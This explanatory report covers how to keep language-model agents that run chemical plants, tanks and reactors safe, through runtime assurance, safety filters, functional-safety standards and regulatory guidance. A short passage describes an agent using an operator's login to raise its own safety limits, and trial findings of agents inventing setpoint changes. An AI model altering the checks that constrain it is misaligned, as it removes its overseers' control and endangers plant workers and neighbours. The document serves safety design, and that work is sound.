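In runtime assurance, the proof of safety covers the protective mechanism and doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. This is a major advantage for AI agents, because the proof still holds if a vendor replaces the language model. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

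Aircraft also have an advantage that many plants lack, because levelling the wings and pulling up is the right response to almost any dive towards the ground. The equivalent for a reactor might be to stop the feed and open the cooling fully, but that would not have worked at T2 Laboratories, where the ingredients were already in the vessel and the cooling had failed.

If the agent regains control from the backup as soon as the process is safe, it may push the process towards the limit again, and repeated switching between the two wears out valves. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which keep the backup in control until the process meets a stated release condition. For a language-model agent, a sensible condition would be that an operator has looked at the plan that caused the handover.

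### Filtering a command

A handover discards everything the agent was trying to do. A safety filter interferes less, changing each command only as much as safety requires. Engineers first write a function *h* of the plant's state that is zero or more when the plant is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining margin one step may use. If *h* starts at zero or above, this rule keeps it there at every later step. When the agent's request breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. A function used this way is called a control barrier function.

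Take a tank that overflows at 10 metres, with a floor area of 2 square metres. An agent controls the pumps and valves, and the filter checks its commands every 10 seconds with γ = 0.2. The margin is the distance to the top:

*h* = 10 − level

At a level of 9 metres, the margin *h* is 1 metre. After the next step it must be at least 0.8 metres, so the level may rise by 0.2 metres. That is 0.4 cubic metres in 10 seconds, or a net inflow (what enters minus what leaves) of 0.04 cubic metres per second. If the agent requests 0.10, the filter cuts it to 0.04. In the next step the margin is 0.8 metres, and the filter allows at most 0.032. The permitted flow shrinks with the margin, so the level never quite reaches the top of the tank.

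The agent's request was not dangerous yet, since 0.10 cubic metres per second would have raised the tank's level only to 9.5 metres in that step. With γ = 0.5, the filter would have let the request through unchanged. The level would then reach 9.9 metres in about 40 seconds, compared with 110 seconds with γ = 0.2. Both settings prevent an overflow in theory, but the slower rise with γ = 0.2 leaves more time for an operator or another device to act if something else goes wrong.

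This calculation assumes that the valve moves almost instantly. If a valve passing 0.10 cubic metres per second took 60 seconds to close, another 3 cubic metres would run in and raise the level by 1.5 metres. A tank at 9 metres would still be within its limit, but it would be certain to overflow. At this flow, the tank is safe only below 8.5 metres. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. A useful *h* therefore has to account for the inflow that can't be stopped in time as well as the current level.

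An engineer can work out the largest safe region for one tank on paper, but this is usually too hard for a plant with dozens of interacting temperatures, levels and pressures. Hobbs and colleagues write that the regions engineers can calculate may be far smaller than the true one. When they are, the filter blocks many commands that would have been harmless.

### A gauge that reads low

The filter can calculate only from the level it receives. Suppose the gauge reads half a metre low and the agent keeps requesting 0.10 cubic metres per second:

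| Time | Gauge reading | Inflow the filter allows | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.50 m | 0.060 m³/s | 9.00 m |
| 10 s | 8.80 m | 0.048 m³/s | 9.30 m |
| 20 s | 9.04 m | 0.038 m³/s | 9.54 m |
| 30 s | 9.23 m | 0.031 m³/s | 9.73 m |
| 40 s | 9.39 m | 0.025 m³/s | 9.89 m |
| 50 s | 9.50 m | 0.020 m³/s | 10 m, overflowing |

Every command passes the check, and the spill continues. The liquid can't rise any higher, so the gauge stays at 9.5 metres and the filter keeps allowing 0.02 cubic metres per second. About 72 cubic metres spill onto the ground each hour.

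If engineers know that the gauge is never wrong by more than half a metre, they can set the filter's limit at 9.5 metres and leave the top 5% of the tank unused. No such margin protects against a gauge that sticks. If the reading stuck at 9 metres, the filter would allow 0.04 cubic metres per second for as long as the pump ran.

A level gauge stuck in this way at Buncefield in December 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an official account by the two regulators that investigated the accident, describes how petrol began flowing into a 6-million-litre tank at 6:50 on a Saturday evening. At 3:05 the next morning, the level on the control-room screen stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. The staff were used to relying on the gauge's three high-level alarms, but all three depended on that reading, so none sounded.

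The tank had a separate switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines. After a test, its lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The firm that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was meant to deter tampering, and did not fit it. The tank overflowed at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6:00, injuring over 40 people.

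No AI was involved, but a filter relying on the same gauge would have kept allowing some inflow all night. The two devices were separate, as good practice requires, but both failed because nobody was looking after either properly. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Staff often fixed it by hand and did not log every failure. According to the Competent Authority, each device's unreliability made the site depend more heavily on the other.

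Fixed code could have caught this fault. In the example tank, a net inflow of 0.04 cubic metres per second should raise the level by 1.2 metres in a minute, so a reading that does not move means something is wrong. Later versions of Buncefield's gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match. But the check requires the flow rate, and Buncefield's supervisors had no direct reading of it for the pipeline filling the tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The check would also miss a gauge that always reads half a metre low, because its reading rises at the correct rate until the liquid reaches the top.

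### "The safety system will catch it"

The safety instrumented system is separate equipment, so a bad gauge or a bad command in the control system should not affect it. Canadian nuclear rules, for example, require safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. The first recommendation in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) was about how fuel depots should determine the safety integrity level they need.

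It is tempting to conclude that an agent can make whatever mistakes it likes as long as the safety system is out of its reach. But that system sometimes fails too, and how often this causes an accident depends on how often the plant needs it:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. Suppose an ordinary plant has one every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and the system fails 1 time in 100. The accident it is meant to prevent then happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. If an agent's mistakes raise the number of demands to 2 a year and the safety system stays the same, the accident happens 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years, which is twenty times as often.

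Above one demand a year, the formula is no longer reliable. Under IEC 61508, the function no longer counts as "low demand" and is rated by how often it fails dangerously rather than by its chance of failing when needed. This is because safety systems usually fail unnoticed. A valve seizes, for example, and stays seized until the next test or demand. If that happens 0.02 times a year and technicians test the valve every year, the fault lasts half a year on average, which gives the 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. With a demand every ten years, technicians nearly always find the fault before a demand occurs. With two demands a year, a demand often comes before the test and leads to an accident. If demands arrive at random, the accident rate is about 0.011 a year, roughly 12 times the original rate instead of the 20 times the formula gives. More frequent shutdowns could also wear the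 valve out faster.

If all 11 of the unsafe proposals that got past the operator in a year would lead to a demand, and the setpoint limits and the filter stop 9 in 10, about one demand a year remains. To get back down to 0.1 a year, those layers would have to stop 99 in 100. They would also have to fail independently, which is doubtful if they read the same gauge.

An agent might also prevent demands by spotting faults early. But this plant has only 0.1 demands a year, so even an agent that prevented all of them would make the plant less safe if it caused more than one every ten years. The case for using an agent is stronger in a plant that already trips often.

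The probability of failure on demand measures only whether the equipment works, not whether its action is enough. In the earlier example, an agent overcools the reactor, lets unreacted liquid build up and then warms it. At 105 °C the safety system shuts the feed and opens the emergency cooling as designed. But if its designers never planned for so much unreacted liquid, the cooling may be too weak to stop the reaction.

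### What the layers leave open

A filter that limits only the vessel's maximum temperature would have allowed that overcooling. The plant has no instrument to measure the unreacted liquid, but engineers could estimate it as the total feed minus the amount that has reacted, which they would infer from the heat carried away by the cooling water. They could then give the filter a second function *h* to limit this estimate. Small errors in the flow readings would accumulate over hours, so the limit would need a generous margin.

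A bigger problem is a hazard for which nobody has written a limit. A filter would have passed the command that caused the fast warming and cracked the glass lining in the earlier example.

Each added layer can also act when it shouldn't. A filter that checks the plant every 10 seconds makes about 3 million checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly shuts the process down, the plant has about three needless shutdowns a year. Each requires a restart, during which an agent's plan has many chances to go wrong. People also get used to exceeding limits that often get in their way. At Buncefield, the supervisors sometimes let the tanks fill past the high alarm, and occasionally past the next alarm above it, when they were short of storage space.

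None of this protection works if the agent can change it. Sha's first condition for Simplex is that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. But an agent using an operator's login on such a system could raise a limit, and the filter could not detect that the new limit was wrong. The limits should therefore be stored in a controller that the agent's account cannot write to. Some safety controllers also have a physical key switch that prevents changes. An agent that writes PLC code should not write or approve the code for its own filter.

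### Which designs keep a guarantee?

Du and Chan's survey of September 2026 compares designs by what the language model does and which guarantee survives:

| What the language model does | Guarantee that survives | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code or designs a controller before it goes into use | Strong | Ordinary verification before the code runs |
| Adjusts the targets, limits or constants of a running controller | The controller's own stability | Safety filter |
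| Chooses the actions itself | Weak, resting on trials | A monitor that blocks unsafe actions |

For physical systems in operation, they prefer letting the model adjust the parameters of a certified controller, which they call the "best guarantee/capability trade-off". The controller keeps its guarantees, and engineers can set explicit bounds on the model's influence. They rank direct control by a language model lowest. They see a use for it only rarely, on slow plants that tolerate delay, and mainly to test what the models can do.

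The ranking is a judgement based on the literature, not on trials that compared the designs on one plant. The examples of parameter adjustment come from cars, ships and truck convoys. The order still seems right because it follows from how much engineers can check before they use the system.

However, the controller keeps its guarantees only if engineers limit how the agent can change its settings. A PID loop tested with a proportional constant of 5 points per degree may oscillate if an agent sets the constant to 50. Engineers would have to establish which values keep the loop stable and allow only those. Even then, switching between two stable settings can make a loop unstable, much as alternating long and short intervals did in Schwarzmann and Lunze's simulation. Control engineers often deal with this by requiring a minimum time between changes.

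Du and Chan regard stability across mode changes that a language model triggers as largely unanalysed. The same goes for how well controllers tolerate uncertain targets and constraints from a model. Underneath both lies the question they consider most important, which is how large the model's errors can be. They treat an error as a disturbance to the control loop. For many loops, engineers can show something like this:

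largest lasting deviation ≤ gain × largest error in the agent's settings

Engineers can calculate the loop's gain, but nobody can yet determine the agent's largest possible error, because a language model's confidence can be as high when it is wrong as when it is right.

A range limit is a crude way to bound an agent's mistakes. If the code accepts only setpoints from 76 to 84 °C, and the right setpoint lies in that range, the agent can never be wrong by more than 8 degrees, whichever model it uses. This doesn't work for mistakes that have no numerical size, such as picking the wrong operating mode or opening the wrong valve.

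The survey also describes conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to estimate how uncertain its next answer is, so that the agent can hand over difficult cases. Its guarantee normally requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and a rare fault may not. Du and Chan think that engineers already have most of the separate safety mechanisms they need but lack a proof that covers a complete system with a language model in it.

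### What the limits cost

Tighter limits reduce the harm an agent's mistakes can do, but they also make its good ideas less useful. How much this tradeoff matters depends on why the company bought the agent. An agent that saves steam by making small changes to setpoints works in conditions for which the plant has years of records, so engineers can restrict it to a narrow range around those conditions and still keep most of the savings. Google set tighter limits and accepted smaller savings when it let its cooling system act directly.

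Fixed limits are a much worse trade-off for an agent meant to handle unforeseen faults. Engineers set the limits for normal operation, so the best response to a fault may lie outside them. If they widen the limits for emergencies, the agent has the most freedom when the digital twin, the backup controller and the filter's model of the plant are least accurate.

One way to reduce this problem is to make the limits one-sided. In the simulated reactor with the fouled cooling surface, the agent's useful move was to cut the feed. Engineers could let an agent cut that reactor's feed by any amount and at any speed, but limit increases to a few per cent an hour. They would have to choose which direction to restrict separately for each piece of equipment. In a furnace that heats oil flowing through tubes, for instance, cutting the flow can overheat the tubes until they burst.

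## Can an AI agent meet functional-safety standards, and what do authorities allow?

A company that surrounds an agent with limits, filters and a safety system still has to convince assessors, insurers and regulators that the plant is safe enough. It usually does this by following IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, or IEC 61511, which adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and other process industries. Regulators commonly treat both standards as good practice, though neither is a law.

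### How the standards deal with failure

Engineers start from the hazard. Suppose the reactor vessel would overheat dangerously about once in 10 years without a safety system, and the company will tolerate that accident once in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most 1 time in 500. The four safety integrity levels (SILs) sort such targets into bands, each ten times stricter than the one before:

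| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Needed more than once a year, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A target of 1 in 500 falls in SIL 2. Engineers treat worn-out hardware and design errors differently when they show that a design meets this target.

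Electronic parts break at random, but across thousands of parts the rate is steady enough to measure. *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026) analyzes a chip that supplies power to a controller and fails about 7 times per billion hours. In 29% of failures, the chip's output drops to almost nothing, which shuts the equipment down safely. In 24%, it passes on nearly its full input voltage and damages the controller, though a protective circuit should catch 60% of those cases. Across all the ways the chip can fail, about 1.7 dangerous failures per billion hours go undetected. The designer can add this figure to those for the sensor, the other electronics and the valve, then compare the total with the SIL 3 limit of 100 per billion hours for the whole safety function.

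A design mistake has no such rate. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and fails when the same conditions arise, as MCAS did on two aircraft. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, which can be removed only by changing the design or the procedures around it. Engineers therefore try to prevent mistakes by writing down what each safety function must do, tracing every requirement to a part of the program and to a test, restricting the programming language to its safer features, and having independent people review the result. The standard's tables call for more of these methods at higher safety integrity levels.

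### Why a language model doesn't fit

In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the line of code that implements a requirement, such as closing the feed valves within two seconds of the vessel passing 105 °C, and to the test that checks it. A trained model has no such line because its training data take the place of a specification, which leaves no list of individual requirements to trace. This explanation comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A developer could put the 105 °C rule in an agent's prompt, but that would only make the model likely to follow it.

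Engineers also like to keep protections separate so they can test each one on its own. If a developer retrains a model to handle blocked strainers better, the new examples may change how it responds to a stopped stirrer, so the developer has to test everything again after every fix. Ordinary measures of test coverage don't help much either. A tester can check that the tests have run every rule in a PLC program, but a typical neural network does much the same multiplications whatever the input, so running all of its code shows very little.

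The standard lets designers count experience in the field. Borres writes that, for hardware, the most demanding grade requires 10 million hours of operation and at least two years' use of at least 10 devices in different applications. The least demanding requires 10,000 hours and one year. In both cases the product must have stayed essentially unchanged. A company that has sold a million chips can easily reach 10 million hours. An agent would need to run in about 570 plants to reach that total in two years, and the vendor might replace the model before then.

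The power chip comes with a list of eight outcomes and a percentage for each, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Published trials have found invented setpoint changes, unnecessary pump starts and forecasts that left out heat losses. Nobody knows what share of all failures these make up or what other kinds of failure there are.

Some parts of an AI system fit the standards. The libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software that engineers can review in the usual way. The trained model that runs on these libraries is harder to fit to the standards.

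### What testing alone would take

A company could try to measure the agent's failure rate instead of arguing from method. The rule of three from the earlier trials also works with hours in place of runs. To be 95% confident that an agent has fewer than λ dangerous failures an hour, testers need about 3/λ hours without one. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, takes 3 × 10⁷ hours, or about 3,400 years for one unit. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁵, the upper limit for SIL 1, takes about 34 years. A single dangerous failure during the SIL 3 test would raise the total to about 5,400 years, and fixing its cause would restart the count.

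Butler and Finelli (1993) made this case for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected an obvious shortcut, which is to run several separately written versions and multiply their failure rates, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similarly discouraging result. For someone who starts with no other evidence about a program and has watched it run for *t* hours without a failure:

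chance of surviving another *x* hours = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

If the only evidence about a program is one failure-free year, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. People usually have other evidence, such as knowledge of how its developers wrote it, and that can justify more confidence. A trained model offers much less evidence of that kind.

Plants running identical agents can pool their operating time. A thousand plants would accumulate 3,400 years in less than three and a half, and 17 plants would accumulate 34 years in two, so a fleet could realistically support a claim at the bottom of the scale. But the plants would all have to keep the same version of the agent, and the experience would only carry over to plants where the agent meets a similar mix of situations. It also seems questionable to run an unproven agent in a thousand hazardous plants to find out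 whether it is safe.

Simulation avoids that danger. Suppose an agent makes a decision every ten minutes and takes 30 seconds over each one. The simulation can skip the time between decisions but can't shorten the 30 seconds, so the test runs at most 20 times faster than real life. A thousand copies running in parallel would get through 3 × 10⁷ hours in about two months. They would make 180 million decisions, which at five cents each would cost $9 million, a large but not unreasonable sum.

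Testers could save most of the money by simulating only upsets. If dangerous mistakes happen only during upsets, and the plant has one upset every 1,000 hours, then 30,000 simulated upsets are equivalent to 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation. But the mix of simulated upsets has to match what the real plant would produce, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. For this reason, TR 5469 also recommends physical tests, which cover far fewer situations but can reveal hazards missing from the simulation and effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

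### AI in the standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, which covers software, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of design techniques. It rates the technique as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 and 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it for SIL 1. A designer can still use the technique by justifying it to the assessor, whereas some other functional-safety standards forbid AI outright. The entry concerns software that corrects faults inside a safety system, and it long predates today's language models. According to TR 5469, the standards committee is reviewing the entry.

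TR 5469 itself imposes no requirements. It offers a way of sorting AI by what the AI does, with usage levels from A to D. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to the reactor vessel:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety function | An agent decides when to open the emergency cooling |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A model checks the safety thermometers for faults |
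| B1 and B2 | Helps only while engineers develop the safety system | An agent drafts the shutdown program |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent writes setpoints and so changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Sits outside it and cannot affect it | An agent writes shift reports from copied data |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. The report does not classify language models by name, but it says deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly in classes II and III. A small network with two inputs, which engineers can test almost exhaustively, might reach class II. An agent that makes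 open-ended plans seems to belong in class III for now.

The levels matter because TR 5469 finds no adequate methods for class III technology at any level from A1 to C. Level D is the only level where the existing standards suffice whatever type of AI is used. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, so a company couldn't put an agent that writes setpoints at level D just because the agent can't touch the safety system. The company would have to show that the agent's limits stop it from causing extra demands.

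TR 5469 also assumes that AI at levels A to C does all its learning before it goes into service. But the notes an agent keeps from one run to the next can change its behaviour much as retraining its model would.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a status page from Albania's standards body, DPS, shows that the committee registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, with circulation listed for 24 August. DPS lists the hardware and systems part three days ahead of the software part.

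The new edition adopts the three classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of the draft first part, which the British standards body released for comment. The draft covers class I software directly, and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification that turns the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. It offers no route for class III software, but it allows SILs to apply to the hardware on which that software runs. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer that runs an unproven agent. The final text may differ.

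TS 22440 isn't finished either. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the requirements part as a project, for use with existing functional-safety standards. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. The new IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the document it relies on for class II.

### What the security agencies advise

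The closest thing to an official position on AI in control systems is the guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies. Its firmest statement, quoted earlier, is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads the people making those decisions.

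The agencies are less strict about ordinary control. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of both safety and delay. The word "limit" implies that some such control is acceptable. They don't define a safety decision, and the boundary between safety decisions and ordinary control is unclear in a reactor. Raising the setpoint from 80 to 82 °C, for example, is routine on most days but becomes a safety decision if the cooling jacket is badly fouled.

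A company that goes ahead should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before the plant switches to conventional automation or manual control. It should test the AI away from the plant first, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in production. The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it. An agent that advises operators can work this way, but one that writes setpoints needs some access to the network.

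The agencies recommend that buyers ask vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, to warn customers if they find signs that the AI can take inappropriate action, and to let the operator switch it off. They also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. This would help accident investigators tell whether an agent or an operator chose a setpoint, which many plants might struggle to do today. The agencies also want companies to ask whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI.

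The document describes every action in it as voluntary and creates no legal duties. It also acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that existing international AI standards are mostly about IT.

The 2026 guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies is stricter in tone. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Until standards and testing methods mature, it says, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also says people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

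Taken literally, this would keep agents away from a reactor's setpoints. But the agencies wrote the guidance for IT systems. It barely covers physical processes and refers readers with control systems to the December 2025 document for governance advice. Some of its advice is also poorly suited to industrial plants. For example, it suggests that several agents could jointly approve a moderately risky action, which gives little protection if they all run on the same model and make the same mistake. Its recommendation to use STPA, the hazard-analysis method described earlier, suits plants much better.

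### What the law requires

The European Union's binding AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the operation of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

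The high-risk duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and the second to AI in products already under EU safety law.

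The Act leaves much uncertain for industrial agents. Chemical plants are not on its list of critical infrastructure, so that entry would not cover an agent running the reactor vessel, however dangerous the reaction. Waterworks are on the list, but the Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An agent that runs the pumps is necessary for the waterworks to function, but its failure could still endanger people, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it is a safety component. Where the Act does apply to critical infrastructure, providers generally assess their own compliance.

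The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is stricter about assessment but covers only machinery, such as presses and conveyors. If a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. Autonomous machines that evolve this way must also stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. A language model may not count as self-evolving once its training is over, though an agent that learns from its own notes might.

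Aviation, which has stronger regulators than most industries, is moving slowly. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

### Does the agent itself need a certificate?

Hardly anyone proposes giving a reactor's emergency shutdown to a language model, partly because evidence is missing and partly because the task is too simple to need one. Closing the feed valves at 105 °C takes one measurement and one comparison. Fixed logic does that in milliseconds, and an agent could only add new ways to fail. CISA's advice on this point looks right, and better models would not change that much.

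Keeping all AI out of safety functions has a drawback, because some hazards have no simple measurement. For example, no single instrument can detect that a person has stepped in front of a car. Carmakers now have a standard for AI that detects such hazards, described in Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026). Developers must define the conditions in which the AI will work, show that the system enforces those limits while running, document their training data, and provide evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. They must also meet the older functional-safety standard. This approach suits a model with one narrow task, such as recognising pedestrians. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that invents its own plans, because nobody can say what a representative range of those plans would be.

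Others would certify the protective layer and leave the agent uncertified. Simplex and runtime assurance follow this reasoning, and their guarantees still hold when the model changes. Beneke makes a commercial version of the same argument. TR 5469 offers some support: where testers can't establish the right answers, it suggests redesigning the system so the safety risks no longer depend on the AI, which moves it to level C. According to BSI, TS 22440 will also cover conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control.

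Both camps keep the agent out of the safety function, but they disagree about how much anyone needs to know about an agent that stays outside it. IEC 61511 partly answers this. It doesn't let a company assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. A company would need evidence to claim even that rate for an agent, and as calculated above, getting it from testing alone would take about 34 failure-free years. Leaving the agent uncertified therefore reduces the evidence needed from thousands of years to tens.

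A company without that evidence can assume a pessimistic demand rate and pay for better protection. The reactor at the start of this section needed a safety function that fails at most 1 time in 500, based on one demand every 10 years. If the company assumes that the agent will cause one demand a year, the function must fail at most 1 time in 5,000. This raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which typically means duplicate sensors and valves and more frequent testing. The extra cost could easily exceed what the agent saves in steam.

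An assessor certifies a protective layer only against its specification, so better hardware does not protect against hazards missing from that specification, such as warming the glass lining too fast. This is the best remaining argument for restricting what an agent may do even when the layers around it are sound.

The assumed demand rate is easy to disprove if it is much too low. If the true rate were one a year, the chance of five or more demands in the first year would be about 1 in 270. A company that saw five should remove the agent's write access until it knew why. A first year with no demands would be much weaker evidence that the assumed rate is right, because an agent that causes three demands a year still has a 5% chance of causing none.
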